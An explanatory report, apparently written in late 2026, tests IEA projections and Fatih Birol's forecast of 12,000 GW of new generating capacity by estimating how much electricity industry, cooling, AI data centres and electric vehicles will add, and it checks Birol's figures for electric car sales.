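More curtailment would reduce this estimate. Grid operators curtail a wind or solar park when they order it to produce less than it could, because the lines are full or nobody nearby needs the power. The 12% capacity factor for solar already includes curtailment at today's level, but that level is likely to rise, since wind and solar supply 17% of the world's electricity now and the IEA expects 27% by 2030. If operators curtailed a further 5% of output from the new solar and wind plants, the loss would be about 540 TWh a year. Batteries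 would recover some of it by storing midday power for the evening.

The same arithmetic gives another reason to doubt that Birol's figure comes from the CPS. Even with fast battery growth, reaching 12,000 GW in that scenario would take about 1,900 GW of new fossil-fuel plants. Together with the scenario's other additions, they could generate about 19,100 TWh a year. Demand grows by the same 10,000 TWh as in the STEPS, so the surplus would be about 8,200 TWh. Older coal and gas plants would have to lose nearly half their output while companies built new ones, and it is hard to see who would pay for the new plants.

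Countries have to meet peak demand as well as yearly consumption, so they have a reason to build more capacity than that consumption seems to require. The IEA's 2025 outlook shows peak demand also rising by around 40% by 2035 in the STEPS, mostly because of cooling.

### What will use the electricity

The table below breaks down the 10,000 TWh of growth in the STEPS by use. The breakdown is approximate because the published figures come from different editions and cover different periods.

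| Use | Growth to 2035 (TWh) | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 3,000 | 30% | 2025 outlook |
| Cooling | 1,700 | 17% | 2026 outlook |
| Appliances | about 1,100 | 11% | 2025 outlook's joint figure with cooling, less cooling |
| Vehicles and other transport | over 1,000 | over 10% | share forecast to 2030, extended |
| Data centres | under 1,000 | under 10% | 2025 outlook |
| Heating | a few hundred | under 5% | inferred from forecast to 2030 |
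| Everything else | about 2,000 | about 20% | remainder |

The figure for industry comes from the 2025 outlook, as summarized by the International Institute of Refrigeration, an intergovernmental body. According to the summary, industry contributes 30% of the growth in the STEPS, "closely followed by appliances and cooling". That must be a combined figure for appliances and cooling, because cooling alone is much smaller. EconoTimes' *Building Cooling Needs Are Overtaking Heating Needs, IEA Says* (2026) gives the newer number for cooling, 1,700 TWh. If cooling and appliances together come to about 2,800 TWh, appliances account for about 1,100 TWh.

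Heating is the hardest use to separate. In the five-year forecast, cooling, data centres and heat pumps together make up almost half of the growth in buildings' electricity demand, and buildings make up 49% of all growth. The three uses therefore account for a little under a quarter of the total. If that share held until 2035, they would add less than 2,500 TWh. Cooling would account for 1,700 TWh of that, leaving less than 800 TWh for data centres and heat pumps. Electric heat for factories is included in the industry row.

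The table's figure for vehicles is probably too low. The IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?* projects over 840 million electric vehicles on the road in 2035. If each used 2 MWh a year, roughly what a car needs for ordinary driving, they would consume about 1,700 TWh a year, only a small part of which is in today's demand. A higher figure would shrink the remainder, which covers uses such as cooking, farm water pumps, and equipment in shops and offices.

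Air conditioning, vehicles and data centres, the causes Birol named, add up to about 3,700 TWh in the table. That is a little over a third of the growth, or about 40% with the higher estimate for vehicles. The IEA attributes rising demand in advanced economies to electric vehicles and data centres, and in developing economies to appliances and air conditioners, which more people can afford as incomes rise. REGlobal, quoting the agency's review of 2025, reports that vehicles and data centres contributed only a small share of that year's growth worldwide, but that data centres made up half of it in the United States.

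### Why industry comes first

News reports of the interview do not mention industry among the causes Birol gave for growing demand, but the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) lists it first, ahead of appliances, cooling, electric vehicles and data centres. At the launch of the 2025 outlook, according to Power Magazine, Birol said that household appliances, industrial processes and air conditioning have driven demand for decades, and that AI, air conditioners and electric cars are now accelerating it. In the interview he seems to have named the causes that are speeding growth up, which are not necessarily the largest.

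Industry contributes the most to growth in electricity demand, mainly because of China. It accounted for half of the growth in Chinese demand over the past five years, and the IEA expects this to continue. China's annual demand is set to rise by about 2,600 TWh by 2030. If half of that comes from industry, Chinese industry will add 1,300 TWh, nearly a quarter of the growth in world demand.

Industry adds far less electricity demand in any other country than in China. In India, it accounts for about 190 TWh, a third of an increase of some 570 TWh. In the European Union, it accounts for around 50 TWh of a 300 TWh increase. Together, industry in China, India and the European Union accounts for about 1,540 TWh, or 29% of world growth to 2030, before counting the United States and the rest of Asia.

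The agency expects electricity use to grow particularly in light industry, which makes goods such as electronics, machinery and processed food. These factories mostly need to run motors and produce moderate heat, which electricity can do easily, whereas steelworks and cement kilns need very high temperatures and still burn a lot of fuel. Some of the new factories make components for the uses Birol named. In the United States, the IEA points to new plants making semiconductors and batteries, which go into data centres and electric cars.

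Industry comes first in the table because the table splits buildings into separate uses. The agency counts data centres, cooling, appliances and most heating as part of buildings, and buildings as a whole account for 49% of growth to 2030, well ahead of industry.

Industry is also the use most exposed to recessions and trade disputes. Weaker manufacturing was one reason world demand growth slowed in 2025, when trade restrictions and weak spending at home held back Chinese industry. In the European Union, industrial consumption fell by about 6% in 2022 and again in 2023, after gas prices soared, and it has barely recovered. If Chinese industry added only half the 1,300 TWh, world demand would grow by about 650 TWh less by 2030. That is more than the whole increase the IEA expects in the United States over the same period, including data centres.

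## Electricity for AI data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers that store files, run websites and business software, and, increasingly, train and run AI models. The world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 1.7% of all consumption, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. An extra 465 TWh in five years is fast growth for one industry, but the agency expects total world demand to grow by about 1,100 TWh every year. On its central projection, data centres would account for about 5% of the 12,000 GW of new capacity that Birol forecasts. Even with faster growth, they would be unlikely to account for much more than a tenth.

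### The IEA's projections

The agency published its first full estimate in April 2025 in a special report, *Energy and AI*. In its Base Case, data centres' electricity use rises from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030 and about 1,200 TWh in 2035. Three other cases vary the assumptions. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and manufacturers resolve the shortages of chips and electrical equipment. In the Headwinds Case, AI earns less than investors hope and local obstacles delay construction. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for computing is the same as in the Base Case, but software and hardware are more efficient.

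Projected data centre electricity demand in 2035 ranges from about 700 TWh in the Headwinds case to about 1,700 TWh in the Lift-Off case. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* puts the Lift-Off figure 45% above the Base Case, at around 4.4% of world electricity demand.

The IEA's central projection for data centre electricity consumption barely changed after a year of heavy investment. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which summarises the agency's 2026 update, gives 950 TWh for 2030. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, found only one significant revision, a lower Lift-Off Case for the next few years. In the 2025 edition, consumption in that case tripled to about 1,250 TWh by 2030. The IEA now thinks shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections make such rapid growth less likely,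 but that growth after 2030 could be higher than it had projected, once factories have expanded and people use more energy-intensive kinds of AI. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) also reports a rough doubling by 2030, based on the November outlook.

AI accounts for most of the growth. The IEA separates "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of specialised AI chips, from conventional ones. The AI-focused group reaches about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times its 2025 level. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides for the agency, puts the growth of conventional data centres at 40%. Those figures imply roughly this split:

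| Electricity use (TWh) | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | about 145 | 465 |
| Conventional data centres | about 340 | about 485 |
| Total | 485 | 950 |

AI-focused sites therefore rise from 30% of the total to about half, and account for over two-thirds of the increase. Headlines have mixed up the two measures. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* refers to the first row, while the Euronews headline refers to the last. The split only approximates AI's share, because conventional data centres also run some AI.

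The IEA expects global electricity demand for all uses to reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres would account for about 9% of the growth.

### From servers to terawatt-hours

Nobody meters all the world's data centres. Four of the largest operators, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, used about 110 TWh in 2024, and even for that total the IEA had to work out Amazon's share from its water use. The agency therefore starts from equipment. It takes industry figures for the servers that manufacturers ship each year, adds them to the servers already running, removes old ones, and estimates how much power the remainder draws. In simplified form,

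electricity (TWh a year) = rated power of servers (GW) × average load × overhead × 8.76.

Rated power depends on the number of servers running and the chips inside them. In 2020, a rack (a cabinet of servers) with 32 of Nvidia's leading AI chips drew about 13 kW. A rack with 72 of its Blackwell generation chips draws about 130 kW, and Nvidia has announced a rack design that will draw 600 kW.

Average load is the power the equipment uses over a year as a percentage of the most it could use. It is well below 100% because operators leave room for growth and breakdowns. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, found that very large data centres used an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity, and smaller shared ones 57%.

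Overhead covers cooling and losses in the power supply. Engineers measure it as power usage effectiveness, the electricity that enters the building divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. The best large sites achieve 1.1 to 1.2, while older ones are at 1.5 to 1.7. Lowering the ratio from 1.6 to 1.2 would cut a site's total consumption by a quarter, but most of the overhead depends on design choices that are expensive to change later.

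A 130 kW Blackwell rack at 75% load, with an overhead factor of 1.2, draws an average of 117 kW (130 × 0.75 × 1.2) and uses about 1 GWh a year. A thousand such racks, containing 72,000 chips, use about 1 TWh a year.

Small changes in these assumptions make a big difference to the world total. In the Base Case, manufacturers ship around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. At 75% load and an overhead of 1.2, one year's shipments would use about 158 TWh a year, but total data-centre consumption grows by an average of only 93 TWh a year. Some new servers replace old ones, and the rest must run well below their rated power. If operators kept old chips for longer or ran new ones at higher load, consumption would exceed the projection without any extra shipments.

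The shipment figures for the next two or three years are firmer than those for 2035, because they reflect orders and factory capacity. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that production of the fast memory that AI chips need can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until the end of 2027.

### What a 1 GW campus needs

Companies usually describe a large AI site, or campus, by its power in gigawatts. Suppose a campus has a 1 GW grid connection, which has to cover cooling as well as computing, and uses 75% of it on average. It then consumes

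1 GW × 0.75 × 8.76 = 6.6 TWh a year.

A 1 GW data centre would use about 6.6 TWh a year at an average load of 75%, or 5 TWh at 57%. These figures assume that the 1 GW covers the whole site. If it covered only the servers, and the site drew 1.2 times as much power as they did, the 75% figure would rise to 7.9 TWh. Announcements often don't specify whether they mean the whole site or only the servers.

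The generating capacity needed to supply 6.6 TWh depends on the source:

| Source | Assumption | Capacity for the campus (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, world average | 12% capacity factor | 6.2 |
| Solar, very sunny site | 25% capacity factor | 3.0 |
| Nuclear | 80% capacity factor | 0.9 |
| On-site gas | 30–70% more than demand | 1.3–1.7 |

The capacities in the solar and nuclear rows match the campus's consumption only over a whole year. The campus uses about 18 GWh a day, much of it after dark, so with solar panels alone it would need perhaps 12 GWh of batteries, and more for cloudy weeks. In practice, other plants on the grid supply it at night. The capacity in the on-site gas row is higher than consumption alone would require because the operator needs spare turbines.

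The same campus could add about 1 GW to a count of new capacity if it runs on gas, or more than 6 GW if it runs on solar. A country that powers its data centres with solar will therefore appear to be building far more for AI than a country that uses gas, even if their computers use the same amount of electricity.

### Why the effect is so large in some places

A 1 GW campus uses about 0.02% of the world's electricity, but in a region with a peak demand of 5 GW it could raise the peak by a fifth. Operators tend to build near each other, in places with fibre-optic cables, skilled workers and customers. More than half of the world's data-centre capacity is in clusters, which the IEA defines as at least 500 MW within a radius of 100 km. In the states and metropolitan areas with the biggest clusters, data centres use as much as 20–30% of the electricity.

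AI has not changed this pattern much. Nineteen of the 21 giant American sites that Kauf describes are less than 65 km from a city of at least 100,000 people, even though a company can train a model far from its users and could build on empty land with cheap power. Each site has a planned capacity of between 600 MW and 5 GW, so many will use more electricity than the nearby city.

The United States has about half of the world's data-centre capacity and about half of the announced additions. Its data centres would therefore have used roughly 240 TWh in 2025, about 6% of national consumption if the country uses some 4,200 TWh. But they accounted for about half of the growth in consumption that year, and Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* attributes the rest to homes, industry and transport.

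That share is likely to persist. The IEA expects US demand to grow by close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, which would add about 440 TWh to a base of 4,200 TWh. If half of the world's 465 TWh of data-centre growth is in the United States, data centres would account for about 230 TWh, or a little over half of the national increase. American utilities had planned for almost flat demand for years, so even 2% growth requires them to build at a pace they are no longer used to.

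The IEA finds that, outside the United States, data centres have driven demand growth in only a few countries, such as Ireland and Malaysia. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. The Canadian province of Alberta invited data centres and received connection requests for 16 GW, more than its peak demand. The grid operator then temporarily limited these connections to 1.2 GW.

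A cluster of data centres can raise or lower electricity prices for nearby households. A data centre that draws power steadily can spread the fixed cost of existing lines and plants over more sales, which lowers the price per unit. If the utility has to build new lines and plants, prices can rise, especially if the data centre then uses less power than its owner promised. Kauf compared US states and European and Asian countries between 2019 and 2024, and found that growth in demand did not necessarily coincide with higher prices. Regulators or utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed rules that make data centres bear more of the risk, such as deposits, minimum bills for up to 20 years and fees for closing early. Few states have required data centres to pay the full cost.

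### On-site gas plants

Some American developers plan to build gas plants beside their data centres to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. The largest such project so far, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and reduced its use of them after getting a 150 MW grid connection. *The IEA Weighs in* notes that developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site capacity but have only 5.6 GW under construction. The IEA examined satellite images of sites with 50 GW of planned capacity and found that around a fifth had at least begun clearing land.

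Reliability is the main technical problem. Breakdowns and maintenance limit a gas turbine's availability to about 85–95% of the year. Data centre operators typically want power for at least 99.999% of the year, which allows about five minutes without it. Developers therefore have to install several more turbines than a site needs at any one moment, and the IEA estimates an overbuild of 30–70%. Spare turbines don't help if their shared gas pipeline fails, so some sites also need to store liquid fuel.

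AI data centres are also hard to power because thousands of chips working on one model start and pause together. In one documented case, the load of an AI training block rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. The turbines developers choose typically take about five minutes to reach full output from a standstill. Batteries have to cover such jumps, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of them by 2030, up from around 5 GW in 2025.

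All this equipment makes on-site power expensive. The agency estimates that it costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour with turbines available 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Developers may accept the difference because electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, and idle chips lose money every day. In Europe, where gas costs more, hardly anyone plans such projects.

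The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants by 2030, mostly in the United States. Because some turbines would be spares, these plants could supply 9–20 GW of demand, which would cover 6–13% of the growth in US data-centre capacity. The grid therefore still has to supply most new sites. Long waits for turbines could also remove the speed advantage of on-site plants.

### Solar and nuclear contracts

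Technology companies also contract for electricity from plants elsewhere on the grid. In a power purchase agreement (PPA), a company promises to buy a plant's output for years at an agreed price. A developer can use that promise to borrow money for a new solar or wind park. In 2025, data-centre operators signed renewable PPAs for more than 40 TWh a year, around 40% of it in the United States. The IEA expects the contracted total to equal half of commercial data centres' electricity use by 2027.

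Under these contracts, a company can buy as much solar electricity over a year as its computers use, but at night the computers run on whatever the local grid provides, often gas or coal. The contracts therefore don't mean that solar parks physically supply half the power. Google and Microsoft aim to match their use with low-emission electricity hour by hour by 2030. The IEA calculates that a mix of wind, solar and batteries can match about 80% of hours at a cost similar to yearly matching, but matching the remaining hours is expensive.

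Companies have turned to nuclear power for electricity at all hours. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, plans to restart in 2027. Amazon has a contract for up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant, also in Pennsylvania. Meta has signed agreements with several suppliers for more than 6 GW.

Most of the firm contracts are for power from existing reactors. They may keep a plant open that would otherwise close, but they add no new capacity, and other customers have to find replacement power. Technology companies have also signed agreements for 45 GW of small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. If all of these reactors opened by 2035, they would provide about a third of the roughly 140 GW of nuclear growth estimated earlier for the decade. That is unlikely, because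 the agreements are mostly conditional and the first commercial units are due only around 2030.

The IEA projects that data centres will require just over 1,000 TWh of electricity generation in 2030, including grid losses. Renewables would supply about 360 TWh, gas about 340 TWh and nuclear about 120 TWh. Coal would supply about a fifth of the total, mainly in China.

### The dispute over the forecasts

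People who think the projection is too low point to what technology companies are spending. The IEA put the largest companies' capital expenditure at over $400 billion in 2025. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, or as much as $740 billion in total. By late October, five companies had committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it isn't directly comparable with a five-year forecast.

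The IEA puts the cost of a leading AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, or $40–50 billion per gigawatt. If the four companies spent their entire yearly $740 billion on such sites, they would get 15–18 GW. At 6.6 TWh per gigawatt, those sites would use about 100–120 TWh a year, slightly more than the 93 TWh that the Base Case adds in an average year. Some of the $740 billion replaces old servers or pays for other things, but the figure also excludes spending by other companies, including Chinese firms.

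The Base Case already assumes spending at roughly the 2026 level. The IEA calculates that the case requires $3.9 trillion of investment over 2026–2030, or $780 billion a year. A higher figure depends on spending continuing to grow. If spending rose by 20% a year from $740 billion in 2026, it would total about $5.5 trillion over five years and pay for about 120 GW at $45 billion per GW. Data centres could then use nearly 1,300 TWh in 2030, close to the original Lift-Off Case. This is an upper estimate, since it leaves out retirements and assumes that every site is running by the end of 2030.

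A shortage of memory chips or financing could prevent this. Memory factories can't supply more than about 25 GW of AI servers a year until late 2027, whatever AI companies offer to pay. The companies also need to borrow, because capital spending now absorbs almost all the cash their businesses generate. They issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. If investors lost confidence, spending could fall quickly.

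Those who think the projection is too high argue first that AI is becoming more efficient. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported that the energy its Gemini assistant uses to answer a typical text question fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours (Wh).

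Ten billion chatbot questions a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year even at a high estimate of 1 Wh each. That is less than 1% of what data centres consume now, so chatbots alone could not justify the planned construction.

But people are also giving AI work that uses much more energy. An AI agent, which plans a task and carries it out in many steps, can use around 50 Wh per task, compared with about 0.3 Wh for a text answer from a large model. The IEA based these figures on tests of openly available models and treats them as rough. At 50 Wh per task, the 320 TWh of growth in AI-focused data centres would power about 17 billion agent tasks a day, or two for every person on Earth. If energy per task fell tenfold, it would take twenty tasks per person a day to use the same electricity. People seem unlikely to request that many individually, but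 companies can also run agents continuously, with nobody waiting for an answer.

So far, use has grown faster than efficiency. AI-focused data centres consumed 50% more electricity in 2025, even though each task needed perhaps a tenth of the energy. If both figures hold across all uses, the number of tasks of constant difficulty rose about 15-fold in a year. Lower costs probably caused some of that increase by making AI worth using for more things. The efficiency figures are therefore weak evidence that total consumption will fall. They do make forecasts beyond a few years unreliable, because consumption is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task, and each changes by a factor of ten or more in a year. Companies could narrow the uncertainty by disclosing how much of their planned capacity is for training, video, agents or other work, but none of those that publish figures per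 question has done so.

Requests for grid connections are the weakest evidence for rapid growth. A developer can apply in several places for one project and build only where it gets power first, so the totals count some data centres more than once. In Texas, requests from large users rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, compared with a record demand of 85 GW in the state. About three-quarters of the earlier total came from data centres. If that share still applied and developers built everything, data centres in Texas would use about 1,100 TWh a year, more than the IEA projects for data centres worldwide in 2030. In the United Kingdom, IET reports that 140 proposed data centres could require 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand.

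The IEA does not base its projection on these requests, so duplicates don't show that its figure is too high. Duplicates are a bigger problem for utilities, which could build plants for customers who never connect.

Earlier forecasts give sceptics a better argument. In *Electricity 2024*, the IEA's upper estimate was that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies could together use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026, up from 460 TWh in 2022. Its estimate for data centres in 2025, excluding cryptocurrencies, is less than half that. Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, found that computing in data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018 while electricity use rose by only 6%. Operators had moved work from inefficient company server rooms to large, well-run sites.

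Operators can't repeat much of that improvement, because the large sites now have little overhead left to remove. Leading AI processors still do 30–40% more work per watt each year, but shipments and power per chip have grown faster. Consumption rose by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's 2025 projection. Spending plans and chip supply make consumption of about 950 TWh in 2030 more likely than a return to flat demand, and the late-2026 budgets suggest that this figure is more likely to be too low than too high. There is much less evidence about 2035.

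### Data centres' share of the 12,000 GW

AI can also change how much energy the rest of the economy uses. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, and that wider use of AI to run factories, buildings and vehicles more efficiently could save about 3% of final energy. The estimate here covers only data centres because these two effects are uncertain and might roughly cancel.

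The mix of plants estimated earlier for the 12,000 GW would generate 16,000 TWh a year, or 1 TWh for every 0.75 GW. The table applies that ratio to the growth in each of the IEA's 2035 cases, after adding 8% for grid losses.

| Case | Use in 2035 (TWh) | Growth from 2025 (TWh) | New capacity (GW) | Share of 12,000 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 700 | 215 | 175 | 1.5% |
| Base | 1,200 | 715 | 580 | 5% |
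| Lift-Off | 1,700 | 1,215 | 990 | 8% |

The actual share could be smaller, because data centres use more gas than the average new customer and some buy power from existing reactors. With the IEA's projected mix for 2030, about 180 GW of new plants and batteries would cover the growth to that year. If the mix stayed the same until 2035, the Base Case would need under 300 GW.

For data centres to account for a very large share of the new capacity, their electricity use would have to grow faster and a lot of it would have to come from solar. Meeting all the growth in the Lift-Off Case with solar panels at the world-average capacity factor would take about 1,260 GW, a little over a tenth of Birol's figure, before counting batteries. To account for a quarter of the 12,000 GW at the average mix, data centres would have to use nearly 4,200 TWh in 2035, more than eight times as much as in 2025 and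 about two and a half times the IEA's highest case.

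## Electricity for vehicles

Electric vehicles used about 250 TWh in 2025, around 1% of the world's electricity. The IEA projects that they will use 1,700 TWh in 2035 in its Stated Policies Scenario, an increase about twice as large as the one it projects for data centres in its Base Case. Birol's figures for electric vehicle sales are less reliable than this projection, and at least one of them is too high.

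### Checking Birol's sales figures

Birol's figure of about 5% for electric cars' share of car sales five years ago is right if he meant 2020, when the share was a little under 5%. By 2021 it was about 9%.

His figure of a third for 2026 is higher than the agency's own forecast. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), published in May, put electric cars at a quarter of car sales in 2025 and forecast 28% for 2026, or 23 million cars. These totals include plug-in hybrids, which have both a petrol engine and a battery that drivers charge from the grid. The IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) later raised the forecast to 29%.

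Sales to the end of October rule out electric cars making up a third of the world market this year. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, a British research firm, counted 17.5 million electric cars sold in the first ten months, according to 金融界's *10月全球新能源汽车销量209万辆重回增长，中国出口创单月纪录* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. A third of a world market of about 80 million cars is nearly 27 million. Sales in November and December would have to exceed 9 million to reach that, but October's were only 2.09 million. Birol may have rounded up considerably, or he may have had Europe in mind, where the IEA expects one in three new cars to be electric this year.

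The claim that sales rose by 60% in nine months must refer only to sales outside China, a restriction that Kommersant left out. Benchmark found that sales worldwide grew by only 5% from January to October. Kiripost's *EV Surge Signals Energy Shift as Crisis Accelerates Clean Power Adoption* (2026) reports that Birol had already said in October that sales outside China had jumped 60% in the first eight months of the year.

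Even for that group, 60% looks too high. Argus Media's *Energy crisis drives demand for EVs in 2Q* (2026) reports IEA data for the first half of 2026 in which world sales fell by 1% and Chinese sales by almost 20%. China bought more than 13 million of the 21 million electric cars sold in 2025, or about 62%. If it had the same share in the first half of that year, sales elsewhere must have grown by

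(0.62 × 20% − 1%) ÷ 0.38 = 30%.

Sales outside China in the third quarter would have had to more than double from a year earlier to bring the nine-month figure up to 60%. That is unlikely, since *Global EV Sales Hit 2.15 Million in September 2026* (Krivevski, 2026) reports that North American sales fell 44% year on year that month. The fall was steeper because American buyers had rushed to buy in September 2025, before a federal tax credit ended.

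The October data give a similar result. Sales fell by 12% in China and rose by 36% in Europe, 24% in North America and about 85% in the remaining markets. By the same method, growth outside China was about 40%. Birol's 60% figure may cover a narrower group of countries, but none of the reports defines such a group.

The weakness in China matters for the longer forecast because most electric cars are there. The IEA expects Chinese sales to stagnate in 2026 for the first time this decade, although they will still exceed 60% of the country's car market. Manufacturers have responded by exporting more, and in the first half of the year they shipped almost as many electric cars abroad as in all of 2025. Buyers had taken only about two-thirds of those cars. The rest, together with unsold exports from earlier months, came to more than a million, so sales outside China could keep rising for a while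 even if production didn't.

### From one car to the world fleet

A car's yearly electricity use is the distance it covers multiplied by the energy it needs per kilometre. For a car that travels 12,000 km a year and takes 0.18 kWh per km from the socket (both round numbers),

12,000 km × 0.18 kWh/km = 2,160 kWh, or 2.16 MWh a year.

An electric taxi that drives five times as far as another electric car would use five times as much electricity. Larger size, motorway speeds and cold weather raise consumption per kilometre.

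The world had nearly 80 million electric vehicles at the end of 2025, not counting two- and three-wheelers, according to pv magazine Australia. About 90% of them were cars. At 2.16 MWh each, 72 million cars would use about 156 TWh a year. The IEA puts the electricity use of all electric vehicles at about 250 TWh and the light-duty share (cars and vans) at around 65% of that, which comes to about 163 TWh.

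This agreement is closer than the method deserves. The fleet was smaller for most of the year, and plug-in hybrids do some of their driving on petrol, so the average car must use somewhat more electricity than a simple division suggests. But the same assumption also works for 2035:

| | 2025 | 2035, CPS | 2035, STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles, without two- and three-wheelers (millions) | nearly 80 | over 450 | 510 |
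| Cars at 2.16 MWh each (TWh) | 156 | 875 | 990 |
| IEA figure for cars and vans (TWh) | about 163 | – | over 1,020 |
| IEA figure for all electric vehicles (TWh) | 250 | over 1,500 | 1,700 |

The agency expects the oil that electric vehicles displace to triple between 2025 and 2030. If their electricity use also tripled, it would rise from 250 TWh to about 750 TWh. Steady growth from 250 TWh to the STEPS figure for 2035 would instead give 650 TWh in 2030. Vehicles would therefore add 400–500 TWh in five years, about the same as data centres. Most of the growth in vehicles' electricity use comes in the early 2030s.

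The total for 2035 is close to the earlier rough estimate of 1,700 TWh, which assumed 840 million vehicles using 2 MWh each, but the match is partly luck. The 840 million probably included electric scooters and rickshaws, which use far less electricity than cars and number around 300 million in the STEPS in 2035. Trucks and buses offset this because they use far more than cars.

Chinese buyers bought more than 200,000 heavy electric trucks in 2025, three times as many as the year before, according to the IEA. If each truck travels 60,000 km a year and needs 1.5 kWh per km, it would use 90 MWh a year, as much as 42 electric cars. Together the trucks would use about 18 TWh a year, or 40% of the roughly 45 TWh that the 21 million electric cars sold worldwide in 2025 would use. Many Chinese trucks may run shorter routes, which would lower their demand.

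In 2025, cars and vans used only about 45% of vehicle electricity in China but nearly all of it in the United States. Electric trucks still cost two to three times as much to buy as diesel ones, but cheap batteries have already made their total cost of ownership competitive in China, and the IEA expects the same in Europe by 2030. With current policies, at least 20% of trucks sold worldwide in 2035 would be electric, as would about 10% of those on the road. Buses are switching to electricity more slowly because long intercity routes are hard to electrify. Electric buses reach around 10% of the world's bus fleet in the CPS and slightly more than 15% in the STEPS.

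In the STEPS, vehicles use about 1,450 TWh more electricity in 2035 than in 2025. Supplying this would take about 1,170 GW of new capacity, or about a tenth of Birol's 12,000 GW, assuming 8% for grid losses and the earlier ratio of 0.75 GW per terawatt-hour. The CPS increase of at least 1,250 TWh would take about 1,010 GW. The two results are close because around 85% of the CPS increase comes from China, where electric cars already compete on price, and Europe, where existing emissions laws push up sales.

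European policy is one of the main risks to the projection. The European Union is considering changes to its car rules that would lower the 2035 outlook, though the IEA still expects electric cars to exceed 90% of European sales. Demand could also be higher than projected. In the net-zero scenario, nearly 800 million electric vehicles use more than 3,000 TWh in 2035.

### Why sales run so far ahead of electricity demand

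Electric cars can make up a quarter of sales but account for very little electricity use, because most cars on the road are old. *Trends in electric cars* (Cronos, 2026), a forum post that reproduces part of the IEA's chapter on cars, puts the electric share at about 5% of the world's car fleet and 13% of China's.

| | Share of new cars, 2025 | Share of cars on the road, 2025 | Share of electricity demand, 2025 |
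|---|---|---|---|
| World | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| China | 55% | 13% | 1.5% |

If 72 million electric cars are 5% of the fleet, the world has about 1.4 billion cars. People buy around 84 million new cars a year, or 6% of the total. Even if every new car were electric, replacing the fleet would take about 17 years at this rate. Electric cars are a quarter of sales, so their share of the fleet grows by only about 1.5 percentage points a year. In China, where more than half of new cars are electric, the share grew by about three points in 2025.

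The same delay would keep electricity demand rising even if electric car sales stopped growing in 2026, because cars already on the road will use electricity for many years. At 23 million sales a year, demand would rise by about 50 TWh annually until owners began to scrap early models in large numbers.

Cars also need little electricity compared with factories and buildings. If all 1.4 billion cars were electric and each used 2.16 MWh a year, they would consume about 3,000 TWh, or roughly a tenth of what the world uses now. Birol overstated electric cars' share of this year's sales as a third instead of 29%, a difference of about 4 million cars. Those cars would use less than 9 TWh a year, so the error makes almost no difference to his capacity forecast.

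In 2035, electric vehicles raise total electricity demand by more than 10% in Europe but by less than 6% in China, where industry and buildings are also using much more.

### When drivers charge

The time of day when a car charges hardly changes how much electricity it uses, but it can change how much capacity the grid needs. A car that uses 2.16 MWh a year needs about 6 kWh a day. A typical 7 kW home wall charger could supply that in under an hour, and the car is parked for most of the rest of the day.

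A million such cars draw an average of only 0.25 GW over the year. Their load at any particular moment could be much higher or lower:

| How a million cars charge | Load while charging (GW) | Added to an early-evening peak (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| All start at 6 pm | 7 | 7 |
| A quarter start at 6 pm, each car every fourth day | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| All share eight hours overnight | 0.7 | 0 |
| All share five hours around midday | 1.2 | 0 |

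The first pattern is unrealistic, since few people need to plug in every day. The second might occur if drivers plugged in when they came home with a low battery and paid the same price at any hour. For the roughly 460 million electric cars in the STEPS in 2035, it would add about 800 GW to evening peaks worldwide, seven times the cars' average load. That is an upper estimate, because many drivers charge at work, at public stations or overnight. Still, 800 GW is nearly a third of the 2,600 GW of batteries assumed earlier for the coming decade, and solar panels could supply almost none of it directly.

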